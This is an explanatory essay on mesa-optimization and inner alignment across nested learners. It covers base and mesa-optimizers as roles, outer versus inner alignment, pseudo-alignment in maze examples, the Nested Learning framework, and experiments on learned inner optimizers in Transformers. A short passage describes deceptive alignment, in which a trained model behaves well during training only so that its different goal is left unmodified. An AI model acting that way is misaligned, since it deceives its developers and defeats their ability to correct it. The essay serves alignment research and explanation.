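# Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers in nested learning: does alignment between adjacent levels carry through?

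## Optimizers, learned optimizers and inner alignment

Mesa-optimization occurs in machine learning when a training process, itself a kind of search, produces a model that runs its own search. The training process is the base optimizer and the model is the mesa-optimizer. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced these terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) because the two searches can have different goals, and a model that searches well for the wrong thing may be dangerous. A trained model can also learn while it runs or train another model, which adds a third level and a third goal to compare.

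### Training as a search

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers set these indirectly, by choosing a loss function, which measures how bad the network's outputs are on a set of training examples, and a learning algorithm, which adjusts the parameters until the loss is low. The usual algorithm is gradient descent. At each step, it computes whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it. In reinforcement learning, where the network chooses actions in an environment, a reward replaces the loss, and training adjusts the parameters to increase the expected reward.

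Developers control the loss, the data and the design of the network, but they do not write the procedure that the trained network follows. Many procedures can produce a low loss on the same examples, and some of them might themselves be searches.

### What makes a system an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of options (outputs, policies, plans) for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly within the system. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches the space of parameter settings for those with a low loss. A route planner also qualifies if it compares possible routes and picks the shortest.

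Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on what happens inside it, so good results alone are not enough. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search. Its designer searched among possible shapes and materials, so the cap has been optimized but is not an optimizer. The same is true of most image classifiers. Training has reduced their error rate, which gives them a purpose, but they generally turn pixels into a label without comparing alternatives against a goal.

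A neural network could still be an optimizer in the full sense if it predicted the outcomes of several plans, scored each outcome and acted on the best. Telling the two kinds of network apart is hard. The 2019 paper acknowledges that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists and that researchers have only a limited view of what networks compute. Hubinger kept to the strict reading when he answered a reader's question under his later post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), saying he meant something that mechanically implements search. He thought that humans would probably count, though not as a central case, and that a "bag of heuristics" probably would not, unless the heuristics guided a planning process.

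### Base and mesa

When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, there are two optimizers to distinguish. The base optimizer searches over learned systems and selects among them using the base objective, such as the loss or the reward. The mesa-optimizer is the learned system, and the mesa-objective is the criterion it uses in its own search. The prefix is meant as the opposite of *meta*, since mesa-optimization happens one level below the base optimizer. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the network itself, insofar as it implements a search, and not to a small agent inside it.

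Why would training ever find such a thing? *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the short answer: a model that has to cope with a wide variety of inputs may do better by searching for a good output than by memorizing one for each situation. This can happen under any training by gradient descent, next-word prediction included. Hubinger and colleagues put a similar thought into a toy model. Suppose the base optimizer has *P* bits of search to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates, and suppose there are *N* kinds of task that each need a separate policy. Building a network that can do *x* bits of search at run time costs *f(x)*. The base optimizer has to spread what is left over all *N* tasks, whereas the network can direct its own *x* bits at whichever task it currently faces. Each task then receives

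$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. As *N* grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not, so the balance tips towards networks that search for themselves. This is a sketch of a pressure and hardly a forecast. The authors grant that its assumptions are questionable, and gradient descent might in any case be unable to reach such a network by a path of small improvements.

Programmers specify the base objective. Nobody specifies the mesa-objective, and two lines from the same paper show why that matters:

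$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big)$$

$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Here θ is the network's parameters and π is a policy, a rule that assigns actions to situations. The lower line describes the network's search, which finds the policy that does best on the mesa-objective. This is an idealization, since real networks would fall short of the best policy. The upper line describes training, which picks the parameters whose policy does best on the base objective. The mesa-objective does not appear in the upper line, so training acts on it only through the behavior it produces.

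The base optimizer selects networks by their outputs, so it cannot separate two mesa-objectives that produce the same behavior during training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an environment in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The base objective rewards lamp light. A network that maximizes lamp light and one that maximizes button presses will both press the button as often as they can.

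The behavioral objective is the objective an outside observer would infer from a system's behavior alone. Formally, it is what a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning would recover, where inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function that would explain observed behavior. Every object has a behavioral objective, but it can be uninformative, as when a bottle cap's objective is to behave like a bottle cap. The concept is more informative for a mesa-optimizer, because its actions result from a search directed at its mesa-objective. Once training is over, the base objective no longer influences what the network does.

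### Outer and inner alignment

H denotes what the human designers want. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between H and the base objective. If developers reward a system for making as many paperclips as possible, they have an outer alignment problem, however faithfully the system pursues the reward. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Even if the reward is exactly right, the trained system may search for something else.

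Human evolution is the standard example of an inner alignment gap. Natural selection favored humans who left more offspring, but *Deep Learning for Physicists* notes that humans act on objectives of their own, such as pleasure, love and curiosity. These went together with having more descendants in the ancestral environment, but they no longer do. People now use contraception, and a taste for sweet food that once led them to scarce nutrition makes many of them overweight. Hubinger and colleagues use the same analogy but warn that it would not survive intense scrutiny. It shows that an optimizer can produce another optimizer with different goals, but it provides little evidence about how often gradient descent will do so.

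Both terms have since changed meaning. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger applied the test to the policy that would be optimal for the mesa-objective, rather than to the objective itself. Under this definition, a mesa-optimizer is inner aligned if that policy does nothing bad by the standards of the base objective. Five years later, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an essay adapted from a document for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, he described outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that models do not generalize in misaligned ways. The 2025 definition has the advantage of applying to a language model whether or not the model runs any search. But it does not include a second objective, which the study of nested learners needs. The 2019 definition makes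 inner alignment a relation between two objectives, so one can ask whether the same relation holds a level further down.

### Robust alignment and pseudo-alignment

Hubinger and colleagues use a maze example to address how closely two objectives must agree to count as aligned. A reinforcement learning agent gets a reward of 1 if it reaches a door and 0 otherwise. In every training maze, the doors happen to be red. A second objective, which gives 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise, is equivalent to the first on these mazes, so an agent that searches for red things earns as much reward as one that searches for doors.

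Now suppose the trained agent enters a maze where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors. If it goes to the blue door, it is robustly aligned, meaning that its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective across distributions, or ranges of situations. If it goes to a red object, it was only pseudo-aligned, meaning that the two objectives agree on past training data but not in every situation that may follow in testing, deployment or further training.

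An agent might also get lost in the new maze and reach nothing, which is an ordinary and less worrying failure to generalize. The pseudo-aligned agent can still navigate well in the new setting, but its objective has not carried over, so it uses that skill to reach the wrong place.

A single blue door in the training set would have distinguished the two objectives. More varied data helps, but it is usually not enough, because many objectives can fit the same data and diverge from the base objective elsewhere. For this reason, the 2019 paper predicts that most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will be pseudo-aligned.

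With enough training on diverse tasks, the same authors think, information about the base objective will end up somewhere in the network. They distinguish three ways in which a mesa-optimizer can then come to score well:

- **Internal alignment:** training adjusts the mesa-objective itself until it robustly matches the base objective.
- **Corrigible alignment:** the network has a model of the base objective among its beliefs about the world, and its mesa-objective points to whatever that model contains.
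- **Deceptive alignment:** the network has such a model too, but acts on it only as a means to a different mesa-objective, for instance so that training will leave that objective unmodified.

Internal and corrigible alignment are both robust. Deceptive alignment is a form of pseudo-alignment, although the network's outputs during training may not reveal it. Mark Xu's post *Does SGD produce deceptive alignment* (2020) illustrates the distinction with an analogy, credited to Buck Shlegeris, about three figures' relation to God. Jesus is internally aligned because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther is corrigibly aligned because he defers to the Bible, and Blaise Pascal is deceptively aligned because he obeys in order to get to heaven. Xu adds that the possible models include one Jesus, a few Luthers and a great many Pascals, so a randomly chosen model that optimizes for the base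 objective is likely to be deceptive. However, gradient descent does not choose at random, so we cannot tell from these numbers alone which kind it tends to find.

### A third level

Some trained models can themselves learn, so the trained model is not always the last level. Large language models, for example, can pick up a new task from a few examples in their input without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. The 2019 paper already cited reinforcement learning experiments in which the trained network seemed to contain a learning procedure. In one, by Wang and co-workers, the network coped with very varied environments without being retrained for each, and the experimenters concluded that it must be running its own learning algorithm.

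Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, looked for such an algorithm directly. They trained Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest sequences a fixed matrix turns each observation *s* into the next, and the network has to work out the matrix from the sequence in front of it. The base objective was the squared prediction error. The hypothesis was that the trained network would fit a small linear model Φ as it read, by taking gradient steps on an objective of its own:

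$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

This is the error that Φ would have made on the sequence so far. The researchers proved that one simplified Transformer layer can carry out exactly one such gradient step if each position in its input holds both the current observation and the preceding one. They then checked whether trained networks arrange their data this way. The networks received only one observation per position, but after training, a linear readout could recover the preceding observation almost perfectly from the first layer's output.

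It is a careful result about small networks and synthetic data. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) analyzes a one-layer linear Transformer and identifies a condition under which training installs a learner of this kind. It also finds that without this condition the trained network will not, in general, perform plain gradient descent, which is a further reason for caution. How far these results apply to large language models is an open question.

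A trained model's inner learner is a learning process that the model runs or produces. In the experiment by von Oswald and colleagues, the inner learner is the only search the network performs, so the levels are easy to miscount. An extension of the maze example shows the three-level case more clearly. Suppose the designers want a robot that can find its way out of any building. They train it by gradient descent, with a reward for reaching doors, and the trained model ends up searching for red things. On entering a new building, the model trains a small route-finder over its first few attempts, and the route-finder scores each route by how much of the camera image is red at the end of it. This example has four objectives.

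| Symbol | Whose objective | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| H | The human designers | Find the way out of any building |
| O0 | The outermost optimizer, gradient descent | Reach a door |
| O1 | The trained model | Reach something red |
| O2 | The model's inner learner | Fill the camera image with red |

The trained model is a mesa-optimizer relative to gradient descent and a base optimizer relative to the route-finder. Inner alignment can therefore hold or fail in two places, between O0 and O1 and between O1 and O2. A link is the inner alignment relation between two adjacent levels. End-to-end alignment is the relation between O0 and O2, whether or not the links hold.

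If O1 is aligned with O0 and O2 is aligned with O1, is O2 also aligned with O0? Does aligning O1 with O0 help to align O2 with O1, or must O0's objective act on O2 more directly?

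## Base optimizer and mesa-optimizer as roles within a pair

Hubinger and colleagues introduced "base optimizer" and "mesa-optimizer" for a case with only two optimizers. The terms are better read as names for roles. One optimizer can fill both roles, just as a woman can be the mother of one person and the daughter of another. If the terms instead named two kinds of thing, training algorithms and a certain sort of neural network, nothing could be both, and the question of inner alignment a level further down would make no sense.

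### The argument

1. "Base optimizer" and "mesa-optimizer" name the two positions in one relation, which holds when A and B are both optimizers and A's search found B.
2. One system can hold both positions, as B in one pair and as A in another.
3. Inner alignment is the absence of a gap between A's objective and B's.
4. Therefore a claim about inner alignment is incomplete until it names a pair.

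The definitions support the claim that "base optimizer" and "mesa-optimizer" are relational terms. In their glossary, Hubinger and colleagues define both by which system does the searching and which one it searches for, without mentioning gradient descent. Whether an optimizer is a mesa-optimizer therefore depends on where it came from. A textbook chapter titled *Inner Alignment* describes a mesa-optimizer as "an optimizer that is optimized by an optimizer".

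Hubinger and colleagues accept that one system can be both a base optimizer and a mesa-optimizer. Their example is Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's picture of a future in which AI services develop further services, which develop others in turn. A service in the middle of such a chain optimizes the service below it and may also be a mesa-optimizer "with respect to the service above it". Scott Alexander's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) gives another example. Evolution produced his brain, and he might build a spreadsheet to work out whom to date. If the spreadsheet somehow became sentient, he writes, it would be a mesa-optimizer relative to him and a "mesa-mesa-optimizer relative to evolution".

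A mesa-optimizer can also be a base optimizer only if it searches through algorithms. A network that searches only through chess moves produces moves, and the robot's route-finder produces routes. Neither search produces another learner, so each system can only be the lower member of a pair.

Inner alignment is defined as a match between two objectives, so calling a model "inner aligned" is incomplete without saying what it is aligned with, just as calling someone "taller" is incomplete without saying than whom.

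### What does not depend on the pair

Whether a system is an optimizer depends on what it computes, regardless of what is above or below it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger said he wanted a definition of this kind because nobody can estimate how often training produces optimizers without first saying what an optimizer looks like inside. One alternative was the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which a system has goals if treating it as having goals predicts its behavior well. But a network that searches and a network that follows a set of heuristics can behave identically throughout training and differ afterwards. Which of the two gradient descent finds depends on its inductive biases, meaning its tendency to arrive at some internal structures rather than others that score equally well.

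A mesa-optimizer runs a search and was itself found by another search. A system can meet the first condition without the second. Hubinger and colleagues describe TreeQN, a reinforcement learning agent that is an optimizer by design because its programmers built a tree search into the network by hand. They also suggest that a sufficiently flexible network could learn a similar algorithm. The two searches might then be the same step for step, and an engineer who looked only at the computation could not tell which one training had discovered. The Go program AlphaGo is a mixed case. Alexander calls it "kind of" a mesa-optimizer because its developers wrote some parts by hand and trained others.

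Whether a system is a base optimizer or a mesa-optimizer depends on which other system it is paired with. Within a pair, the roles are a matter of historical fact, just as it is a fact who someone's mother is. The base optimizer is the system whose search found the other.

### Numbering the links

In *Alignment Problems All the Way Down*, Peter Barnett numbers the alignment problems instead of relying on the terms "base" and "mesa". In the symbols used for the robot, Level 0 alignment is between human values (H) and the base objective (O0), Level 1 is between the base objective and the mesa-optimizer's objective (O1), and Level 2 is between the mesa-optimizer's objective and that of an optimizer it creates (O2). In 2023 Barnett called the post confused and gave up its advice to avoid mesa-optimizers altogether, but the numbering does not depend on that advice.

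His own maze example uses positions in place of colors. Gradient descent trains an agent to reach the exit of a maze, and in training the exit is always at position (10, 10). The agent learns to aim for (10, 10). While running, it creates a new algorithm to find a route there, and this algorithm maximizes its distance from the origin. With *x* for the agent's position and *e* for the exit's, one can write the three objectives as

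$$O_0:\ \min \lVert x - e \rVert \qquad O_1:\ \min \lVert x - (10,10) \rVert \qquad O_2:\ \max \lVert x \rVert$$

Suppose the training maze runs from (0, 0) to (10, 10) and every position in it is reachable. All three objectives then favor the same corner. If someone moves the exit or enlarges the maze, they separate:

| Maze | Best position for O0 | Best for O1 | Best for O2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to (10, 10), exit at (10, 10), as in training | (10, 10) | (10, 10) | (10, 10) |
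| Up to (10, 10), exit at (3, 8) | (3, 8) | (10, 10) | (10, 10) |
| Up to (20, 20), exit at (10, 10) | (10, 10) | (10, 10) | (20, 20) |
| Up to (20, 20), exit at (20, 20) | (20, 20) | (10, 10) | (20, 20) |

With the exit at (3, 8), the route algorithm's behavior fits the agent's objective but not gradient descent's. In the large maze with the exit in the far corner, it happens to fit gradient descent's objective but not the agent's. Whether the route algorithm does what it should in these mazes therefore depends on which objective is used as the standard.

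### "Outer" and "inner" move as well

Outer alignment concerns the gap between what somebody wants and the base objective. In the pair made up of the robot's trained model and its route-finder, the base objective is O1. If O1 fails to match O0, the model selects a route-finder by the wrong standard. The mismatch looks like an outer alignment failure relative to that pair, but it is an inner alignment failure relative to the pair made up of gradient descent and the model.

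| Gap | Barnett's name | Relative to gradient descent and the model | Relative to the model and the route-finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| H and O0 | Level 0 | Outer | Further up |
| O0 and O1 | Level 1 | Inner | Outer |
| O1 and O2 | Level 2 | Further down | Inner |

This stretches the 2019 definition a little, since it mentions the intentions of programmers and O0 is a formula. The double naming still appears in Barnett's evolution example, where natural selection is at the top and humans are its mesa-optimizers. A human who builds an AI to maximize paperclips, thinking that a successful factory will bring happiness, has made the standard outer alignment mistake, and Barnett labels the machine "outer-misaligned" in his table. But he also puts it at Level 2, where the failure is a mismatch between a mesa-optimizer and the optimizer it created. Both labels are correct because they apply to different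 pairs.

The shift matters most when people are diagnosing a failure. Suppose the robot enters a building with a blue exit door and a red fire extinguisher, and it drives to the extinguisher. The route-finder's engineer would report that the route-finder had worked well but the model had given it the wrong target. The training engineer would report that the reward for reaching doors was fine but the model had learned the wrong objective from it. The engineers agree on every fact, but they would seem to disagree if one wrote "outer failure" and the other "inner failure" without naming the pair.

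Now suppose the robot stops at a large window, where a red mural across the courtyard fills the camera image but is out of reach. This time the gap is between O1 and O2. It is less clear how to classify the case for the pair of gradient descent and the model, since the model's own objective has not changed and only its tool has gone wrong. One could call that incompetence. Barnett would call it an inner alignment failure for this pair too, on the grounds that the system as a whole ends up optimizing for something other than the base objective.

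Even when the pair is named, people can disagree about whether a failure is outer or inner, because they disagree about what an objective includes. In *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, John Wentworth counts the training environment as part of the objective. He takes outer alignment to require that every system that does well in training also does well in deployment. If a policy behaves badly in deployment but was the best possible policy in training, then training rewarded a bad policy, which is an outer failure. If it was not the best, the optimizer failed to find a better one, so inner alignment problems arise only from imperfect optimization. By this standard, contraception is an outer failure of evolution, because a desire for it did not reduce reproductive fitness in an environment that had none. Masturbation is an inner failure, because it was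 possible in that environment and evolution did not remove it.

Richard Ngo objected in the comments that no training environment is identical to the real world, so nearly every problem would count as an outer one. Hubinger replied that his definition of outer alignment covers only the objective function, judged on all possible data. In the robot example, every training door was red, so a model that sought red things got a perfect score in training but went to the extinguisher in the new building. This is an outer failure by Wentworth's definition but an inner failure by Hubinger's, because a reward for reaching doors would have been correct in the new building too. Hubinger's usage fits nested learners better because it keeps the comparison between two objectives.

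In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo proposes calling a failure outer if it is due mostly to incorrect training rewards and inner if it is due mostly to inductive biases. This works well for one pair, but with three levels a single cause can fall under both headings. The inductive biases of gradient descent led the model to seek red things instead of doors, and the model's preference for red then became the incorrect reward in the route-finder's training.

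### Humans above gradient descent

If the roles are relative, gradient descent need not be at the top level. Engineers search through training processes when they choose the architecture, data and learning rate, run experiments, and keep the set-ups that work. The optimizer in the bottle-cap example was also a human designer.

In *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent* (2020), Edouard Harris treats the human designer as the base optimizer and gradient descent as the mesa-optimizer. The human wants a low loss, but gradient descent stops wherever the gradient is zero, which may be at the lowest possible loss or only at a local minimum, a point lower than its surroundings. Harris imagines two training runs that differ only in their starting parameters, one of which reaches the lowest possible loss and the other a local minimum. He regards them as equally successful at what gradient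 descent does, since both drove the gradient to zero, even though the first run comes closer to what the human wanted.

He then defines an optimizer's capability *C* as the amount by which it improves its objective over many steps, and relates the two members of a pair by

$$C_{\text{base}} = \alpha \cdot C_{\text{mesa}}$$

where α measures how well the mesa-optimizer is aligned with the base optimizer. Someone who hands a goal to a subordinate gets as far as the subordinate's ability times the fit between their goals. One odd consequence is that a larger network need not make gradient descent more capable, since it may drive the gradient to zero equally well on a small one. Extra neurons instead raise α.

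The numbers are not very reliable. Harris said in the comments that his formula for gradient descent's objective was wrong, and he conceded that α is not uniquely defined, because the scale of an objective is partly arbitrary. But the form of the definition still holds, with α defined for a pair of optimizers and not for either one alone.

Harris uses the loss as the human's objective and so leaves aside whether the loss captures what the human wants. If H replaces the loss in that role, the gap between H and O0, usually called outer alignment, becomes the gap between a human search and the training process it selected, which has the same form as inner alignment. Evolution could likewise be placed above the humans. The structure doesn't determine where to stop, and the reason to stop at H is that it is the objective the designers care about.

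Counting the engineers as optimizers also weakens one argument that mesa-optimizers are unlikely. Even if no path of small improvements leads gradient descent to a network that searches, engineers who want capable systems can change the architecture or the task until one does.

### Objections

One might object that the two objectives differ in kind, because programmers write down a base objective while training finds a mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues stress this contrast when they introduce the terms. If a base objective had to be written down, O1 could never be one.

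"Risks from Learned Optimization" allows a base objective to be learned, since it identifies the base objective with the "reward model" in a proposal by Leike and co-workers, in which a network learns the reward. Nobody wrote that objective down, but training still uses it to select a policy. The objective at the lower end of a pair can also be written explicitly. Barnett thinks a model is most likely to create further optimizers if humans let it write and run its own programs, and such a program could contain an explicit loss function that anyone can read. Whether an objective is written or found still matters for checking a link. Developers can read O0 but have to infer O1, and at the next link they may have to infer both objectives.

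A more technical objection starts from the distinction between mesa-optimization and meta-optimization. A meta-optimizer's task is to produce a good optimizer, as when a program tunes gradient descent. Hubinger and colleagues set this case aside because the task is itself optimization, whereas a mesa-optimizer can arise from any task for which search is useful. A model that deliberately trains a route-finder, or an engineer who deliberately picks a training algorithm, would seem to be doing meta-optimization, to which the concept of inner alignment was never meant to apply.

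*Meta* refers to one layer above the base optimizer and *mesa* to one layer below it. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger described mesa-optimization as what happens when gradient descent "itself becomes a meta optimizer". An optimizer found beneath gradient descent is a mesa-optimizer relative to gradient descent, which is a meta-optimizer relative to it. Both terms apply to the service in the middle of Drexler's chain. *Risks from Learned Optimization* also allows that researchers can pursue meta-learning, the training of systems that learn, by using mesa-optimization.

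The distinction does track intention, but intention bears on only one of the two dangers that Hubinger and colleagues describe. Unintended optimization is by definition absent when someone set out to build an optimizer. A mismatch of objectives is still possible, because an engineer may intend to produce a learner and get one that pursues the wrong objective.

The strongest objection concerns what kind of thing a base optimizer is. Hubinger and colleagues generally mean "a straightforward optimization algorithm", not an intelligent agent that chooses to create a subagent. They add in parentheses that some of their considerations also apply to such an agent, but they don't say which ones.

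*Inner Alignment* distinguishes a subagent, which is a part of an agent, from a mesa-optimizer, which is the product of an optimizer's search. The route-finder may run inside the model's computation and so be part of the model, but it is a mesa-optimizer relative to the model only because the model's search found it.

Only some of the 2019 reasoning applies when the base optimizer is intelligent. A model that selects route-finders purely by their results cannot distinguish between two that have produced the same results, and gradient descent has the same limitation when selecting models. Alexander's reason for expecting mesa-optimizers to have proxy goals does not carry over. He argues that a base optimizer is usually too simple to know that it has an objective, so it selects the first proxy that works tolerably well. A model that can plan might instead test its route-finder in a building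 full of red decorations, or decide not to build one. How often gradient descent produces misaligned models is therefore poor evidence of how often those models would produce misaligned learners.

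## What counts as a level and which levels are adjacent

The robot example stipulates three levels, but real systems don't come with their levels numbered. While a language model is in training, its weights change once per batch of text, its optimizer keeps a running average of past gradients, and its attention layers take in new information with every word. Whether that makes one level or three, and which levels are adjacent, depends on the criterion used. Researchers have proposed counting searches, update speeds, or wholes and parts.

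### Counting by search

Hubinger and colleagues define a level as an optimizer. Two levels are adjacent if one level's search produced the other, with no optimizer in between. A component that doesn't search adds no level, however much it computes. The researchers therefore use "learned algorithm" for whatever training produces, and "mesa-objective" only if that algorithm runs a search.

This criterion yields few levels, and each has an objective that could direct competent behavior to the wrong end. But applying it requires looking inside the system, and it assumes that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective. Hubinger and colleagues make this assumption, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for such an objective.

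### Counting by update frequency

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) counts levels without requiring a judgment about what is searching. It describes a model and its training procedure together as a set of optimization problems, then sorts them by speed.

A component's frequency is the number of times it changes per unit of time, where one unit is one update step over one data point. Suppose each data point is a sequence of *L* tokens (words or pieces of words). Weights that change once per sequence have frequency 1, and a memory that changes at every token has frequency *L*.

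Component A is faster than component B, written A ≻ B, if either of two conditions holds:

- A has the higher frequency.
- The frequencies are equal, but computing B's state at time *t* requires A's state at time *t*.

If neither component is faster than the other, they share a level. A nested system is then an ordered set of *K* levels, where level *k* contains one or more problems of the form

$$\big(\mathcal{L}_i^{(k)},\ \mathcal{C}_i^{(k)},\ \Theta_i^{(k)}\big)$$

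Here 𝓛 is the problem's objective, 𝓒 is its context (the data it learns from), and Θ is the set of possible parameter values. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters, although Behrouz and colleagues later also allow components that compute an exact solution in a single step.

*Nested Learning* places slower components at higher levels, so pre-training, the slowest process, is at the highest level. But its figures number pre-training as the first level, so "slow" and "fast" are less likely to mislead readers than "high" and "low".

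These definitions do not require one level to depend on another, which limits their use for alignment. Behrouz and colleagues note that they use "multi-level" to describe their optimization procedure, whereas in classical multi-level optimization the problems themselves form a hierarchy. Two levels can therefore be adjacent in update speed without one training the other.

The definitions also pair each component with the objective used to update it, which may differ from the objective it pursues afterwards. The robot's weights would appear next to the reward for reaching doors, because that reward trained them. Its preference for red would appear only if the model uses it to update something else, such as the route-finder's parameters, so an accurate diagram of the levels could still leave out an inner alignment gap.

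### Momentum as a level

Plain gradient descent moves the weights *W* according to the latest gradient. Gradient descent with momentum keeps a running total *m* of past gradients and moves the weights by that total:

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \eta\, g_{t+1}, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - m_{t+1}$$

Here *g* is the gradient of the loss at the current weights and η is the step size. Both *m* and *W* change once per data point, so they have the same frequency. But the new weights depend on the new momentum, while the new momentum depends only on the old weights. The tie-break therefore makes momentum the faster component, so there are two levels.

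Behrouz and colleagues also give momentum an objective of its own. The update above is the solution to a small optimization problem:

$$m_{t+1} = \arg\min_m\ \Big\{ -\langle m, g_{t+1}\rangle + \tfrac{1}{2\eta}\lVert m - m_t\rVert^2 \Big\}$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. The first term rewards agreement with the latest gradient, and the second penalizes moving far from the old total. Setting the derivative to zero gives back the running total.

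The algebra is correct, but it works for any quantity updated by addition. If a bank account holds *b* and someone deposits *d*, the new balance is the number *b′* that minimizes −*b′d* + ½(*b′* − *b*)². That doesn't give the account a goal of resembling its deposits. Without the penalty, the momentum objective has no best value of *m*, since a longer *m* in the same direction always scores better. Nothing in the optimizer compares candidate values of *m* either, so the objective only describes the update rule, as a bottle cap's behavioral objective describes what the cap does.

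Momentum can still hurt training. The running total usually shrinks by a factor of about 0.9 at each step, and Behrouz and colleagues calculate that gradients more than 43 steps old then contribute less than 1 percent of the total. If training moves on to a new task, momentum soon retains almost nothing from the old one, and the weights may drift in directions that damage what the network learned before. Momentum's short memory fully explains this failure, so there is no need to assume that it has a competing goal.

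### Linear attention as a level

Attention is the part of a Transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones. In linear attention, three learned matrices turn each token into a key *k*, a value *v* and a query *q*, and the layer keeps a memory matrix *M*:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = M_t q_t$$

The memory changes with every token and the three learned matrices change once per sequence, so this time frequency alone separates two levels. The memory, too, has an objective on this account:

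$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}(M; k_t, v_t) = -\langle M k_t, v_t\rangle, \qquad \nabla_M \tilde{\mathcal{L}} = -v_t k_t^\top$$

A gradient step with learning rate 1 subtracts this gradient from *M*, which is exactly the update.

The objective has more content than momentum's, since it rewards the memory for mapping each key to a vector that points towards the matching value, but it still describes remembering imperfectly. If an empty memory is given the same pair twice, with a key of length 1, it returns *v* for that key after the first presentation and 2*v* after the second, whereas a process optimizing for recall would have stayed at *v*.

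Layers that use the delta rule take gradient steps on the squared error ‖*Mk* − *v*‖², so presenting the same key and value again changes nothing once *Mk* equals *v*. This objective has a target, and the size of each update depends on the distance to it. If any hand-written memory rule has a goal, this kind is the better candidate.

### Does the inner objective do any work?

One way to test whether an inner objective matters is to improve or reverse it and see what happens to task performance. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) did both in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*. They studied layers whose memory is a small neural network that the model trains as it reads, using a loss that measures how well the network maps keys to values. The usual interpretation is that the network memorizes the key-value pairs and the query then looks one up.

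On that interpretation, better memorizing should improve performance. But running more gradient steps in the inner loop of trained models lowered the inner loss and made performance steadily worse, both in language modeling and in rendering a scene from a new camera position.

They then replaced gradient descent in the inner loop with gradient ascent, so each step made the fit worse, and retrained the models from scratch. In a separate test, they used the key in place of the query.

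| Inner loop | Language model perplexity (lower is better) | Rendering quality in decibels (higher is better) | Image classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Key in place of query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Reversing the objective made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues explain this by proving that such an inner loop can be rewritten as a form of linear attention if its final layer is linear. The outer training process can then compensate for the reversed sign by learning values of the opposite sign.

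The ascent result is weaker evidence against the inner objective than it seems. With a dot-product loss, moving away from *v* is the same as moving towards −*v*, so one could argue that the inner objective survived and only its targets changed sign. The result with extra steps is harder to explain away, because the trained model stayed fixed. The experimenters added those steps, and outer training had tuned everything else to the original number, so the model was not optimizing harder on its own, even though the result resembles pseudo-alignment exposed by stronger inner optimization. The simpler conclusion is that the inner loss describes how the layer updates but is a poor guide to what the layer contributes.

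Liu and colleagues restrict their argument to layers with a key-value loss. For these layers, they rewrite optimization as linear attention, while Behrouz and colleagues use much the same equivalence to rewrite linear attention as optimization. The equivalence therefore cannot settle whether such a layer has a goal, and only experiments that alter the objective can answer that question.

### Inner learners that training finds

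Engineers wrote the inner update in these layers by hand, whereas mesa-optimization concerns searches that training discovers. The hypothesis that ordinary Transformers contain such a search goes back to *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), an earlier paper from von Oswald's group. The early experiments trained networks explicitly to solve regression problems in context, so it was not very surprising that they contained a learner. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained their later networks only to predict the next item.

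The researchers began with a single layer of linear attention and gave it each observation already joined to the previous one. After training, the layer's weights matched the theoretical construction for one gradient step almost exactly, and its error converged to that of one well-tuned step. In six-layer networks, a formula with 16 parameters per attention head could replace the original 3,200 with almost no drop in performance. The researchers also trained linear readouts on successive layers and found that the next item became easier to decode with each layer, as expected if the network optimizes gradually.

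Standard seven-layer Transformers gave similar results on linear, partly hidden and nonlinear systems. Their error fell with the length of the context almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the theoretical algorithm. The researchers had tuned that algorithm to perform as well as possible, not to imitate the network, which makes the match more convincing.

A single gradient step from Φ = 0 cannot show which objective a network is descending, because the squared error and the dot-product objective both give the same step, a sum of the products of each observation with its predecessor. The deeper networks take several steps, which can distinguish the two objectives because only the squared error has a minimum to approach. On a strict reading of the 2019 definition, it is still debatable whether the objective is "explicitly represented", since the network can take these steps without ever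 computing the loss.

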